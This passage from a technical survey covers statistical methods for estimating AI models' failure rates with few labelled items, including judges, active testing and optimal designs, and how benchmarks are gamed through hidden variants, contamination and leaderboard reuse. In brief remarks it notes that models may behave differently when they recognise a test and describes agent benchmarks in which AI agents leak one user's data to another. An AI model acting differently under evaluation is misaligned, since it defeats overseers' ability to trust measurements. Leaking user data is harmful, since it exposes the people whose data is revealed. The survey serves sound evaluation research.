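Almost all the methods had larger errors on tested models whose pattern of right and wrong answers differed more from that of the calibration models. The plain average's error did not grow with this difference, because it does not use data from other models.

Later work supports the finding about stronger models. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) calibrated its methods on the bottom 50% or 70% of models and tested them on the top 30%. The methods could use 10% of each benchmark's items and 30 calibration models. A plain average over randomly chosen items beat every method except the bias-corrected estimate on all four measures, two for scores and two for rankings. The confidence intervals for the random average and the bias-corrected estimate overlapped. But when the tested models were similar to the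 calibration models, both did significantly worse than the paper's favoured methods. The choice of method therefore depends on whether the evaluator expects the new model to resemble the old ones.

Helm and colleagues found that item response models can be inaccurate even without a deliberate gap in strength. In their replay, earlier models had answered different subsets of the questions, which left less data for estimating each item's difficulty. With eight questions per task, the item response method had an average error of 34 points on one suite of benchmarks and 14 on another, compared with 9 and 8 for the plain sample score. An ensemble that used the similarity of models' answers instead of item difficulties had average errors of 7 and 5.

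*Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) examines how random selection can be unstable from one draw to the next even when its average error is low. If a leaderboard tests every model on the same random subset and that subset happens to be easy, all the estimated failure rates will be too low, though the ranking may still be correct. Ling and colleagues conclude from their survey that no single fraction of items can be safely removed from every benchmark.

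### The bias-corrected estimate

The method that held up on stronger models uses predictions without relying on them to be right. The evaluator draws n items at random from a pool of N and runs the tested model on them. A predictor ŷ then estimates the mark on every item in the pool from the calibration models' marks on it. The estimate is

(average of ŷ over the whole pool) + (average of y − ŷ over the tested items).

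The second term corrects the first. Suppose the predicted failure rate is 8% for the pool and 10% for the 50 items drawn, but the model fails 14% of those 50. The prediction was 4 points too low on the sample, so the estimate for the pool is 8% + 4% = 12%.

If the predictor is fixed before the draw, the estimate is unbiased even if the predictions are poor, because the average residual in a random sample is an unbiased estimate of the average residual in the pool. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt fitted their predictor to the same 50 marks, which can introduce a bias that disappears as the sample grows. They call the method augmented inverse propensity weighting, after a technique for missing data. It takes the simple form above because every item is equally likely to be selected.

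The method helps more when its predictions are better. If the predictions are correctly scaled and have correlation ρ with the real marks, the standard error is about √(1 − ρ²) times that of a plain average when n is small compared with N. With 50 items, the method cut the average error by 30% for similar models and by 13% for stronger ones. By this formula, those reductions correspond to correlations of about 0.7 and 0.5. With 200 items, the reductions were only 12% and 2%, partly because many of the benchmarks are so small that 200 random items cover much of the pool.

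Zhang, Dorner and Hardt conclude that no method beats a plain random average with twice as many items. Their averages support this for stronger models, where 100 random items gave an error of 3.1 points and the best alternative with 50 items gave 4.0. But their averages contradict it for similar models, where the regression with 50 items had an error of 2.9 points and 100 random items gave 3.3. Doubling the sample is still the safer choice if the budget allows it, because the accuracy of a random average does not depend on which earlier models are in the table.

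### Errors of several points and a failure rate of 2%

An error of 5 or 7 points makes an estimate useless for a model that fails 2% of the time. Reporting a failure rate of zero without running any tests would be off by only 2 points. This comparison is somewhat unfair because the replay studies averaged their errors over benchmarks on which many models fail far more often. Most methods should have smaller errors when failures are rare, because marks vary less.

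With plain random sampling of 50 items and a failure rate of 2%, the average error is about 1.5 percentage points, and there is a 36% chance of seeing no failures. If the regression's 37% improvement carried over to this case, the error would be 0.9 points, still almost half the failure rate. None of these studies tests whether it does. It may not, because a model that fails only 2% of a benchmark is likely to be stronger than most of the models used to calibrate the items, and the regression did worst on such models.

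The bias-corrected estimate avoids this danger but gains little, because individual rare failures are hard to predict. Suppose a tenth of the pool has a failure rate of 15% and accounts for three quarters of all failures, while the rest fails about 0.6% of the time. Even a predictor that identifies the risky tenth perfectly has a correlation of only 0.31 with the marks, so using it to correct a random sample lowers the standard error by only 5%. Using the same knowledge to divide the pool into two groups and apply Neyman allocation lowers it by 27%, from 0.70 percentage points to 0.51 with 400 items. For rare failures, past results are more useful for deciding where to draw random items than for predicting the marks on items nobody has run.

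Selecting items because they separate strong models from weak ones can also distort the mix of failures. *MemRiskBench* (Jiang, Yuan and Li, 2026) uses 120 scripted episodes, split equally among five kinds of risk, in which AI agents can misuse stored information, for example by revealing one user's data to another. When the researchers held out one model and chose 24 episodes using the other four, 20 of the 24 came from one kind of risk, the handling of conflicting facts. The subset ranked the four reference models perfectly, but the held-out model averaged 81.2% on it and 77.5% on the full set. With only 24 episodes and one held-out model, that difference could easily be due to chance. The lopsided mix is a clearer warning, because four episodes give little information about the other four risks.

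Even without bias, estimating a 2% failure rate takes a large sample. A standard error of half a percentage point requires 784 random items. With 400 items and eight failures, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.9% to 3.9%.

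## Experiments with randomly drawn items and known selection probabilities

A design-based estimate of the failure rate stays unbiased even if a surrogate is used to set the selection probabilities, because the evaluator knows those probabilities and still draws the items at random. Most experiments on such methods also use tables that already contain every item's result. They repeat the random draw hundreds or thousands of times, which shows how widely the estimates scatter around the pool's true average.

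### Inverse-probability weighting

Let πᵢ be the probability that item i enters the sample and yᵢ its mark, 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. For a pool of N items, the estimate is

(1/N) Σ yᵢ/πᵢ,

where the sum runs over the sampled items. Item i enters the sum with probability πᵢ and then contributes yᵢ/πᵢ, so its average contribution is yᵢ. The whole estimate therefore averages to the pool's failure rate. Horvitz and Thompson published this estimator in 1952, and the weights used earlier in importance sampling follow the same principle.

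Suppose a model fails 60 items in a pool of 1,000, and a surrogate flags 200 items as risky. The evaluator tests each flagged item with probability ½ and each other item with probability ⅛, for about 200 tests in all. If 40 of the failures are among the flagged items, the sample contains on average 20 flagged failures and 2.5 others. The raw share of failures is about 11%, well above the true rate of 6%. Weighting each failure by the inverse of its selection probability gives 20 × 2 + 2.5 × 8 = 60 failures, or 6% of the pool.

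If the flags are worthless, only 12 of the 60 failures are among the flagged items. The sample then contains on average six flagged and six unflagged failures, and the weighted total is 6 × 2 + 6 × 8, again 60. The surrogate's quality affects only the standard error, which is 1.3 percentage points with the useful flags and 1.9 with the worthless ones. Testing every item with probability ⅕ would give 1.5 points, so using a bad surrogate can give a less precise estimate than using none.

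### Correcting the estimate with predictions

The bias-corrected estimate from the replay studies extends to unequal selection probabilities. If ŷᵢ is the predicted mark on item i, the estimate is

(1/N) Σ ŷᵢ + (1/N) Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)/πᵢ.

The first sum is over the pool and the second is over the sampled items. As before, the estimate is unbiased for any predictions fixed before the draw.

The method has been known as *prediction-powered inference* since 2023. In AI evaluation, the predictions usually come from a judge, a model that reads each response and marks it cheaply, while experts mark a random sample. The evaluator can multiply the predictions by a number λ, which reduces their influence when the judge is poor. If experts mark n responses, the judge marks N others, and λ has its best value, the variance is

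(σ²/n)[1 − ρ²/(1 + n/N)],

where σ² is the variance of the expert marks and ρ is their correlation with the judge's marks. Even unlimited judge marks reduce the variance only by the factor 1 − ρ².

Using the judge's marks without correction is risky even if the judge is accurate. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) considers questions with two possible answers and models that correctly answer every question the judge gets right, plus some that it gets wrong. Each of those additional correct answers disagrees with the judge and counts as a failure, so the judge ranks the models in reverse order. In a less extreme case with real models, the judge was Llama 3 70B, which scores 79% on the MMLU knowledge test, and it badly scrambled the order of the ten best models.

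### The limit on label savings

Dorner and colleagues also proved a limit on how much the correction can save, assuming pass/fail marks and a uniform random sample. If the judge's rate of agreement with the true marks is at least 50% but no higher than the tested model's score, ρ² is at most ½. In that case, no unbiased estimator that uses only the marks can do better than one with twice as many expert marks and no judge, so the judge saves at most half the expert marks, however many responses it marks.

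The limit is severe when failures are rare. If the tested model fails 2% of the time, a judge that is wrong on 2% of responses is no more accurate than the model. For 1,000 responses that include 20 failures, the table gives the number of expert marks needed, with free and unlimited judge marks, to match 400 expert marks without a judge.

| Failures the judge finds | False alarms | Agreement | ρ² | Expert marks needed |
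|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 0 | 98% | 0 | 400 |
| 10 of 20 | 10 | 98% | 0.24 | 304 |
| 20 of 20 | 20 | 98% | 0.49 | 204 |
| 10 of 20 | 0 | 99% | 0.49 | 202 |
| 20 of 20 | 5 | 99.5% | 0.80 | 82 |

The first three judges all agree with experts 98% of the time, but one of them saves no marks and another saves almost half. The agreement rate alone is therefore a poor measure of how useful a judge is.

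In experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench, a test of chatbot answers, the possible savings stayed below half except when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. Savings on MMLU were often far smaller. Savings increased in every case when the judge gave a probability instead of a verdict, but they exceeded half only for models weaker than the judge.

A judge can replace more expert marking if judging is easier than the task itself, for example when the judge can compare an answer with a reference solution. If the judge makes a fraction ε as many mistakes as the tested model, the limit on the gain rises from a factor of 2 to 2/ε. The theorem does not cover samples in which some items are more likely to be drawn than others. When Dorner and colleagues divided the items into groups, the judge still rarely more than doubled the value of the expert marks compared with ordinary stratified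 sampling.

### Active testing

*Active testing* uses a surrogate to decide which items to label. Kossen and colleagues introduced it in 2021, and Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, describe the original procedure:

1. Train a surrogate on the labels collected so far.
2. Use it to predict the tested model's loss on every unlabelled item.
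3. Draw one item with probability proportional to its predicted loss.
4. Obtain the correct label, record the loss and repeat.

Because the probabilities change after every draw, the method uses a version of inverse-probability weighting called LURE, the levelled unbiased risk estimator. For a pool of N items and a budget of M labels, the mth draw has weight

v = 1 + [(N − M)/(N − m)] × [1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1],

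where q is the probability of drawing that item from those that remain. Under uniform sampling, q is 1/(N − m + 1) and every weight is 1. With 1,000 items and 100 labels, an item drawn first at a tenth of the uniform probability has a weight of 9.1.

A 2022 version instead estimated the average loss from labels that the surrogate predicted for the whole pool. This makes the estimate model-based, and errors in the surrogate go directly into it. Berrada and colleagues wanted to use a fairly crude surrogate that needed little compute, so they preferred LURE.

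Retraining a surrogate after each label takes too much computation for large language models. Berrada and colleagues instead put a few randomly chosen labelled examples in the surrogate's prompt and never updated it. Their surrogates could be smaller than the tested model, and in one case a 7-billion-parameter model was used to test a 70-billion-parameter one. They also showed that the tested model does not have to be run on items outside the sample. Across four text-classification tasks, such as detecting hate speech, the typical error was 32% lower than with uniform sampling.

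That figure is a median of squared errors in estimating the average logarithmic loss, a penalty that grows with the model's confidence in a wrong answer, so it doesn't show how well the method estimates a failure rate. Active testing did poorly in one case, with the larger surrogate and a dataset with many wrong labels. A good surrogate can rate a mislabelled item as easy, which makes the item unlikely to be drawn. If it is drawn, its loss and weight are both large.

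Berrada and colleagues also proposed estimating the error from a single run by resampling the weighted losses many times. Their nominal 95% intervals for the error contained its true value 88% of the time. The method has no theoretical guarantee because it treats the draws as independent, although each draw depends on the earlier ones.

### Neyman allocation with a surrogate

*Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, from May 2026, adapts active testing to models that write out answers instead of choosing a category. The evaluator first runs a smaller model ten times on every item and groups its answers by meaning. The method then has four steps:

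1. Calculate each item's *semantic entropy*, which is −Σ p ln p over the shares p of the ten answers with each meaning. It is zero if all ten answers agree.
2. Put the items with zero entropy in one group and divide the rest into four groups of equal size, from low to high entropy.
3. Let p_h be the average share of answers in group h that agree with the most common answer to their item. Give the group a number of labels proportional to N_h(√(p_h(1 − p_h)) + 0.75), where N_h is its size.
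4. Draw items at random within each group and average the group failure rates, weighted by group size.

In step 3, √(p_h(1 − p_h)) replaces the unknown standard deviation in Neyman allocation. The smaller model's consistency is only a rough guide to the larger model's failures, so the added constant of 0.75 limits how much a bad guess can increase the variance. The bracketed factor lies between 0.75 and 1.25, so no group's sampling rate can exceed another's by more than two thirds. The variance is therefore at most 1.67 times that of proportional allocation, apart from rounding.

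Suppose the zero-entropy group contains 40% of the pool and four other groups contain 15% each. p_h is 1 for the zero-entropy group and 0.9, 0.8, 0.65 and 0.5 for the others. With 70 labels, the zero-entropy group gets 21 and the others get 11, 12, 13 and 13. Without the constant, the formula would give the zero-entropy group no labels, even though it is the largest, and any confident mistakes there would go undetected.

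The experiments covered four benchmarks, with 3,000 simulated draws for each setting. With 70 labels, the method reduced mean squared error by up to 28% compared with uniform sampling. The table shows how many labels each method needed to reach the same error.

| Benchmark | Surrogate and tested model | Uniform sampling | Approximate Neyman | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux | Qwen 3.5 4B, 9B | 200 | 144 | 28.0% |
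| MMLU-Pro | Qwen 3.5 2B, 4B | 340 | 266 | 21.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond | GPT-5.4 Nano, GPT-5.4 | 30 | 22 | 26.7% |
| MMBench | Qwen3-VL 2B, 4B | 80 | 68 | 15.0% |

The method saves an average of 22.9% of labels. This figure leaves out the surrogate's computation, and the surrogate has to answer every item in the pool ten times, or about 120,000 answers for MMLU-Pro. The method is therefore worthwhile when expert marking is the main expense. A program can check the answers in all four benchmarks, so the results do not show how well the method works when marking is unreliable.

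Further tests on MMLU-Redux separated the effects of grouping and allocation. Grouping with proportional allocation reduced the mean squared error by 9% on average, and approximate Neyman allocation raised the reduction to 16%. Exact Neyman allocation, calculated from the tested model's full results, raised it only to 17%, so any substantial further improvement would have to come from better groups rather than better allocation. Differences of a few points are partly noise, since the approximate method did better than the exact one at one of the five budgets, 100 labels.

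### Why individual weights did worse

In the same paper, the authors tested LURE with two uncertainty scores. One used the surrogate's uncertainty about each successive token, which rises when the same answer can be worded in many ways. The other used semantic entropy, which avoids that problem. Neither version beat uniform sampling on any of the four benchmarks with 100 labels, so the authors concluded that the weights caused the poor results.

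A surrogate is sometimes confident about an item that the tested model fails. LURE then rarely draws the item, but gives it a large weight when it does. At the weight of 9.1 calculated above, one such failure adds 9.1 percentage points to an estimate from 100 labels, compared with 1 point under uniform sampling. As with a poor proposal in importance sampling, the estimate is still unbiased but has a large variance, because most samples miss such items and the few that include them give estimates that are far too high. The grouped method gives all items in a group the same weight, and the weights are similar across groups.

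These results seem to contradict the success of LURE in Berrada and colleagues' experiments. The tasks and losses differed, but the measure of error may also matter. A few samples with enormous errors raise the mean squared error but hardly change the median squared error. An evaluator who will run the test only once should care about those rare samples.

### How often to pay for a reliable mark

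So far the number of expert marks has been fixed. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, instead fix the total cost and choose how often to use each of two raters. A cheap rater marks every response at cost c_g, and an expensive, reliable one also marks a response with probability p at cost c_h. Let V be the variance of the reliable marks and D the mean squared difference between the two raters' marks, which for pass/fail marks is the share of responses on which they disagree. With T responses, the variance of the estimate and its cost are

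(1/T)(V − D + D/p) and T(c_h p + c_g).

Multiplying the two removes T, and setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives the best rate:

p = √[(c_g/c_h) × D/(V − D)].

If this exceeds 1, which happens when D is above Vc_h/(c_h + c_g), the expensive rater should mark everything.

Suppose a model fails 10% of the time, so V = 0.09, and a judge that costs a hundredth as much as an expert is wrong on 5% of responses. The formula gives p = 0.11, so with a budget for 400 expert marks, the judge marks about 3,280 responses and the expert marks 367 of them. The standard error falls to 1.22 percentage points, from 1.5 when the whole budget is spent on expert marks.

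The policy can also let p depend on the item. If u(x) is the expected squared error of the cheap rater on item x, the best p is proportional to √u(x), capped at 1. This has the same form as Neyman allocation, with the cheap rater's typical error in place of the standard deviation. If the judge in the example is wrong on 1% of the items in one half and 9% in the other, the expert should mark 5% and 15% of them, respectively, and the standard error falls further, to 1.10 points.

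These figures depend on the evaluator knowing the judge's error rates, and learning those rates requires expert marks. Angelopoulos and colleagues identify this "cold-start" problem and judges' poor estimates of their own uncertainty as the main practical difficulties. The cost c_g should also include running the tested model. If a run costs as much as an expert's mark, then under the formula the evaluator in the example should have the expert mark every response. At a failure rate of 2%, a judge that is wrong on 2% of responses does not help under this policy at any price.

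### MultiPPI as a c-optimal design

An evaluator may have several judges with different prices. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues, March 2026) presents a method for this case, called MultiPPI, which calculates how many responses to send to each combination of raters, such as an expert with two judges or one cheap judge alone.

Let μ be the vector of average marks, one entry for each rater. The target is a′μ, where a has a 1 for the expert and 0 for every judge. Sending a response to a set I of raters costs c_I and returns one mark from each of them, with covariance matrix Σ_I. If n_I responses go to set I, the information matrix for μ is

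M = Σ n_I Σ_I⁻¹,

with each inverse padded with zeros for the raters not in I. The evaluator minimises a′M⁻¹a subject to Σ c_I n_I ≤ B, with a generalised inverse if M is singular. This is the c-optimality criterion with a in place of c. The sets of raters play the role of items, and the budget is a sum of money, as in the earlier designs with unequal prices.

The only difference from the classical problem is that one observation returns several measurements. *Computing Optimal Designs of multiresponse Experiments reduces to Second-Order Cone Programming* extends Elfving's theorem to this case. If the counts n_I need not be whole numbers, the same steps as in Elfving's construction lead to the solution. The estimate multiplies the average marks from set I by a vector λ_I, and it is unbiased if these vectors, padded with zeros, add up to a. For given vectors, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality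 gives the best counts, and the variance becomes

(1/B)(Σ √c_I √(λ_I′Σ_Iλ_I))².

Each term √(λ_I′Σ_Iλ_I) is the length of a transformed vector. Minimising a sum of such lengths under linear constraints is a *second-order cone program*, which standard software solves quickly. With one measurement per observation, each length is an absolute value and the problem reduces to Elfving's linear program. MultiPPI rounds the resulting counts down to whole numbers.

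If the covariances are known, no estimator within the budget has a smaller worst-case mean squared error than MultiPPI, even a nonlinear or biased one. In practice, Cowen-Breen and colleagues estimated the covariances from 250 responses that every rater had marked. They compared MultiPPI with prediction-powered inference, run with each judge alone and with all the judges together. The three tasks were estimating how often people prefer one chatbot to another, finding errors in mathematical solutions and checking biographies against known facts. MultiPPI had the lowest mean squared error at every budget.

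In the chatbot task, the best simple method used only Gemini 2.5 Flash when the budget was small, and both Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro when it was large. Using Pro alone was never best, because it cost four times as much as Flash and its scores were no more closely correlated with people's preferences. A constant bias in a judge's scores does not affect the judge's value, because the correction removes it.

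MultiPPI used the same 250 responses to estimate both the covariances and the failure rate, which introduces a small bias. At large budgets in the biography task, its 95% intervals contained the true value about 94% of the time. With only ten fully marked responses, coverage was far below 95% for every method, although MultiPPI still had the smallest mean squared error.

### Designs for decisions

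Evaluators often want to make a decision, such as whether an update has improved a model, rather than report a number. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) presents SOLD, a method for making this decision. Experts label one prompt at a time and stop once the evidence is strong enough to call the update better, worse or unchanged within a tolerance.

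For each prompt, the outcome Y is 1 if only the new version answers correctly, −1 if only the old one does, and 0 otherwise. The target θ is the average of Y over the pool. A judge supplies a predicted outcome m(x) for every prompt, with average μ. If r(x) is the chance of drawing prompt x relative to uniform sampling, one label gives the estimate

Z = μ + (Y − m(x))/r(x),

which combines inverse-probability weighting with prediction correction.

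The test works like a series of bets. To show that θ is above the tolerance δ, it starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies it by 1 + λ(Z − δ) after each label, where λ is the size of the bet. If θ is no greater than δ, the wealth does not grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 40 is at most 1 in 40. SOLD uses this threshold to keep the chance of a wrong decision below 5%, no matter when labelling stops. The guarantee holds only if no possible label, however unlikely, could make the wealth negative.

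Neyman allocation does badly because of this requirement. Suppose the judge gives a 99% probability that only the new version answers a prompt correctly, and 0.5% to each of the other outcomes. The predicted outcome is 0.985 with a standard deviation of 0.157, so Neyman allocation rarely draws the prompt. If it draws the prompt at a fifth of the uniform rate, a label of −1 would contribute (−1 − 0.985)/0.2, or −9.9, to Z. Every bet has to be small enough that such a label would not wipe out the wealth, so the wealth grows slowly even if no such label appears.

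For θ = 0.09 and δ = 0.05, a bound proved by Zhou and colleagues implies that a test with this design needs at least about 900 draws to reach a wealth of 40. If the prompt is drawn at the uniform rate and no other prompt limits the bets more, the bound is about 180 draws. The best design therefore makes each prompt's selection probability at least proportional to how far its outcome could fall below the prediction. Neyman allocation instead uses the standard deviation, which shrinks towards zero as the judge becomes confident, even though the outcome could still fall below the prediction by close to 2.

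In simulations with 3,000 prompts, Neyman allocation needed more labels when the judge was more accurate. In the hardest case, where the true improvement was 0.07 and the tolerance 0.05, it needed 1,426 labels with a 93.3% accurate judge and 2,743 with a 99.9% accurate one. SOLD needed fewer labels with a better judge: 1,535 at 84.1% accuracy and 518 at 99.9%.

The next table gives the average number of labels relative to SOLD, in 40 simulated settings and in eight comparisons of real model versions on MMLU-Pro. All the designs in the table used the same betting test.

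| Design | Simulations | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| SOLD | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Uniform sampling with judge correction | 1.16 | 1.36 |
| Half Neyman, half uniform | 1.64 | 1.82 |
| Uniform sampling without a judge | 2.45 | 5.41 |
| Neyman allocation | 6.49 | 9.47 |

Uniform sampling with a judge's correction came second and is much simpler, so most of the benefit of a good judge in these tests came from correcting the estimate rather than from choosing the prompts. A bad judge increases the number of labels needed but does not invalidate the decision. When the simulated judge was badly overconfident, SOLD needed about twice as many labels as a version that recalibrated the judge's probabilities along the way.

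These results are not evidence against Neyman allocation for estimating a failure rate on a fixed budget. Mean squared error weights each possible result by its probability, so a very unlikely label has little effect on it. A guarantee against wrong decisions has to hold even if the judge's probabilities are wrong, so it must allow for the worst possible label. The earlier upper bound for a test without failures favoured proportional allocation for a similar reason.

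## Evidence from benchmarks that are reused or gamed

Classical design theory assumes that the choice of items does not affect the model's answers. This assumption often fails for benchmarks in use. A developer can score many variants of a model on the same items and publish only the best result, train a model on the items, or fix failures only on the items an evaluator is known to use. The model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Fresh items correct the bias from picking the best variant, and an unpredictable random draw prevents a developer from targeting a subset. Neither helps if the model recognises every test.

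### Choosing the best of many variants

Suppose a developer has 50 variants of a model, each with a true failure rate of 10%, and scores each one on 100 items. If the scores are independent, each variant's number of failures follows a binomial distribution with mean 10 and standard deviation 3. Let F(j) be the probability that one variant has at most j failures. The lowest of the 50 counts then averages

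Σ (1 − F(j))⁵⁰ ≈ 3.9,

where the sum runs over j = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The best variant therefore has an average measured failure rate of 3.9%, although no variant is better than 10%. The usual 95% interval around a measured rate of 4% runs from 0.2% to 7.8% and misses the true rate. With 400 items, the lowest rate still averages about 6.8%. Testing the winner again on fresh items removes the bias.

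Real variants fail many of the same items, so their scores tend to rise and fall together. If every pair of scores has correlation ρ, the bias is multiplied by about √(1 − ρ). In the example with 100 items, it falls from 6 percentage points to a little over 4 at a correlation of 0.5, and to about 2 at 0.9.

Yang and Chen (2026) point out in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* that the relevant correlation is between published scores. They fine-tuned five versions of a small model and scored them on two benchmarks, weighting the benchmarks equally. The correlation was 0.90 across individual items but 0.46 for the combined score. The smaller benchmark had less than 9% of the items but contributed 91% of the score's variance, and the versions agreed less on it. When they resampled whole subjects of the larger benchmark instead of single questions, the correlation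 between scores rose to 0.92. The size of the bias therefore depends partly on which items count as independent.

Choosing among prompts creates the same bias. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched for good prompts for 11 open-weight models on mathematics and law questions. The highest score among the candidate prompts exceeded a reference value by an average of 1.0 to 3.1 percentage points, depending on the subject and search method. These figures overstate the bias, because the reference value weights all candidates nearly equally, and the best prompt may really be better than average. In the same experiment, they also repeatedly picked the best prompt on some of the items and scored it on the rest. The highest score exceeded the resulting estimate by 0.7 to 0.9 points, which is a better measure of the bias.

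Evaluators can create the opposite bias when they build a benchmark. *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, by shash42, gives an example in which the evaluator runs a leading model and keeps only the 30% of items it fails, so the benchmark launches with a failure rate of 100%. If models' failures were independent, another equally good model would fail only 30% of the kept items, which would look like rapid progress.

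### Reusing hidden items

The bias can grow much faster when each submission uses the scores of earlier ones. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on a leaderboard with hidden yes-or-no answers. The participant submits random lists of answers, keeps those that score above 50%, and combines them by majority vote. Each kept list agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. By a normal approximation, 400 random lists scored on 4,000 hidden answers produce a combined list that appears to be about 57% accurate but would be right half the time on new questions.

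Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, reveals less about each submission:

1. Calculate the new submission's failure rate on the hidden items.
2. If it is lower than the displayed rate by more than a fixed step η, display the new rate, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
3. Otherwise, display the old rate again.

The displayed rate can fall only about 1/η times, which limits the number of possible histories of displayed rates. The participant's submissions depend on the hidden items only through this history, so ordinary error bounds apply once the history is fixed. Adding the error probabilities over all possible histories gives a guarantee that holds for every strategy. With k submissions and n items, the displayed rate differs from the best true failure rate so far by at most order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). The attack on an ordinary leaderboard produces an error of order √(k/n), which grows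 much faster with k.

The Ladder's guarantee is too weak to be useful with a few hundred items. For 50 submissions and an error of at most 4 percentage points with 95% confidence, Blum and Hardt's bound requires more than 500,000 items. They also tested a practical version that displays a new rate only if the improvement exceeds its estimated standard error. With 4,000 hidden answers, this version withstood a form of the attack adapted to it. On 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle competition, it gave nearly the same rankings as the original leaderboard. That competition had little overfitting, so this result shows only that the Ladder does little harm when there is little overfitting to prevent.

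The Ladder guarantees the accuracy of the best result so far, but does not give an accurate rate for every submission. A participant with several accounts can also learn more from it. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of items needed to control the error grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

The reusable holdout also allows repeated questions about other submissions. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) gives an algorithm for it called Thresholdout. In a model test, the developer would have a practice set and the evaluator would keep a hidden set. When the developer asks for a model's failure rate, the evaluator compares the rates on the two sets. If they differ by less than a slightly randomised threshold, the evaluator returns the practice rate, which reveals very little about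 the hidden items. Otherwise, the evaluator returns the hidden rate with random noise added, and can do this only a fixed number of times.

With high probability, Thresholdout keeps every answer within a chosen margin of the true rate until its budget runs out. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the number of hidden items, as long as few of the questions reveal overfitting. In a synthetic experiment with 10,000 hidden items and random labels, the ordinary procedure reported 63% accuracy for a classifier whose true accuracy was 50%. Thresholdout prevented this overfitting, although Dwork and colleagues used a lower threshold and less noise than their proof requires.

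Both guarantees assume that the hidden items are independent draws from the target distribution and that developers learn about them only through the reported results.

### The audit of Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard now called Arena, shows users two anonymous answers and asks which is better. It converts the votes into scores, and a 400-point lead means winning ten times as often as losing. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) audited the leaderboard in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, using records of about 2 million comparisons. The audit covered 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They also collected comparisons from the site between January and March 2025, which they used to identify 27 model variants that Meta tested privately before releasing Llama 4, 10 private variants from Google and none from academic laboratories. Providers could see the scores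 of private variants without having to publish them. Several members of the team worked for Cohere, which had models on the leaderboard, as the paper discloses.

The size of the resulting bias is disputed. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a simulated bias of about 50 points for 20 variants in one passage and about 100 points for 10 variants in another. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objects that these figures depend on an arbitrary choice of how widely scores vary. LMArena estimates the bias at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says fresh votes make it disappear.

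A rough calculation supports LMArena's figure for equally good variants. With 3,000 votes per variant and a win rate near 50%, the standard error is about 6 points on the Arena scale, so the best of 50 independent scores would be about 14 points too high on average. If the variants differ in quality, choosing the one with the highest score also tends to select one that users prefer. LMArena considers this a benefit, but a model that wins more votes on Arena may be no better at other tasks.

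Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069. The difference is about 1.1 standard errors, so it is consistent with chance, as LMArena says. Four other models scored between the two copies, which shows how much rank can depend on chance when models are close together. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, a difference of about 2.2 standard errors.

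Arena first responded to the paper by saying that it publishes scores only for publicly released models. The software developer Simon Willison objected that this ignored the main problem, since a company could test dozens of variants and then release the one with the highest score.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a policy updated on April 30, 2026, still allows private testing of several variants. Arena marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until the released model has enough fresh votes. Waiting for fresh votes removes the bias completely only if the final score excludes the earlier ones. If Arena pooled 3,000 early votes with 2,000 fresh ones, about three fifths of the original bias would remain.

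Outsiders rarely know how many variants a company tested, so Yang and Chen calculate how many hidden variants a published lead could survive. They examined 394 leads between neighbouring models from different providers on another site, the Open LLM Leaderboard, and found that 391 lacked statistical support even assuming no hidden variants. The top model's lead would survive 27 hidden variants only if every pair of variants had a correlation of at least 0.69, or 0.85 after allowing for uncertainty in the other inputs. Their method does not cover variants that a developer created in response to earlier benchmark scores.

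The audit provides good evidence that private testing took place, but it cannot show how much this raised any model's rank, because Singh and colleagues could not see the private scores of other companies' variants. Providers with more models on Arena tend to have higher scores, but many also have more computing power, staff and data, which could also raise their scores.

### Training on the items

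A model that has memorised an item can pass it without having the ability the item is meant to measure. If a model has a true failure rate p and has memorised a share s of the pool, its measured failure rate is (1 − s)p. For example, a model with a true failure rate of 10% that has memorised 30% of the items will fail only 7% of the pool. A random sample from the pool also gives 7% on average, so random selection does not correct the error once the pool has leaked.

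The usual check is to write fresh items and compare the model's failure rates on the old and fresh sets. With 400 items in each set, the standard error of the difference is about 2 percentage points, so a true gap of 3 points would often go undetected. Having an 80% chance of detecting that gap requires about 1,350 items in each set.

A gap also does not prove memorisation, because the fresh items may be harder. To check this, the evaluator can run both sets on an older model trained before either existed. If the new model's gap is larger, the difference between the gaps estimates the effect of contamination. This estimate assumes that any change in difficulty affects both models equally, which is doubtful when one is much stronger. The extra comparison also adds noise.

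Training on similar items can raise scores without memorisation. Singh and colleagues gave models the same amount of fine-tuning but varied the share of Chatbot Arena data. Raising that share from zero to 70% increased the win rate on Arena-Hard, a fixed test based on Arena prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. Because the researchers controlled the training mixture, this is stronger evidence of cause than the audit. LMArena objects that Arena-Hard has only 500 prompts and uses an AI judge, so the result does not show that results in human votes would improve as much. It also doesn't show that companies trained on Arena data to raise their scores.

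Models can also find shortcuts. According to shash42, at least half the questions in MMMU-Pro, a benchmark meant to test understanding of images, can be answered correctly without the image. New questions written in the same way would have the same weakness, so comparing results on old and new questions would not reveal it.

### Targeting a published subset

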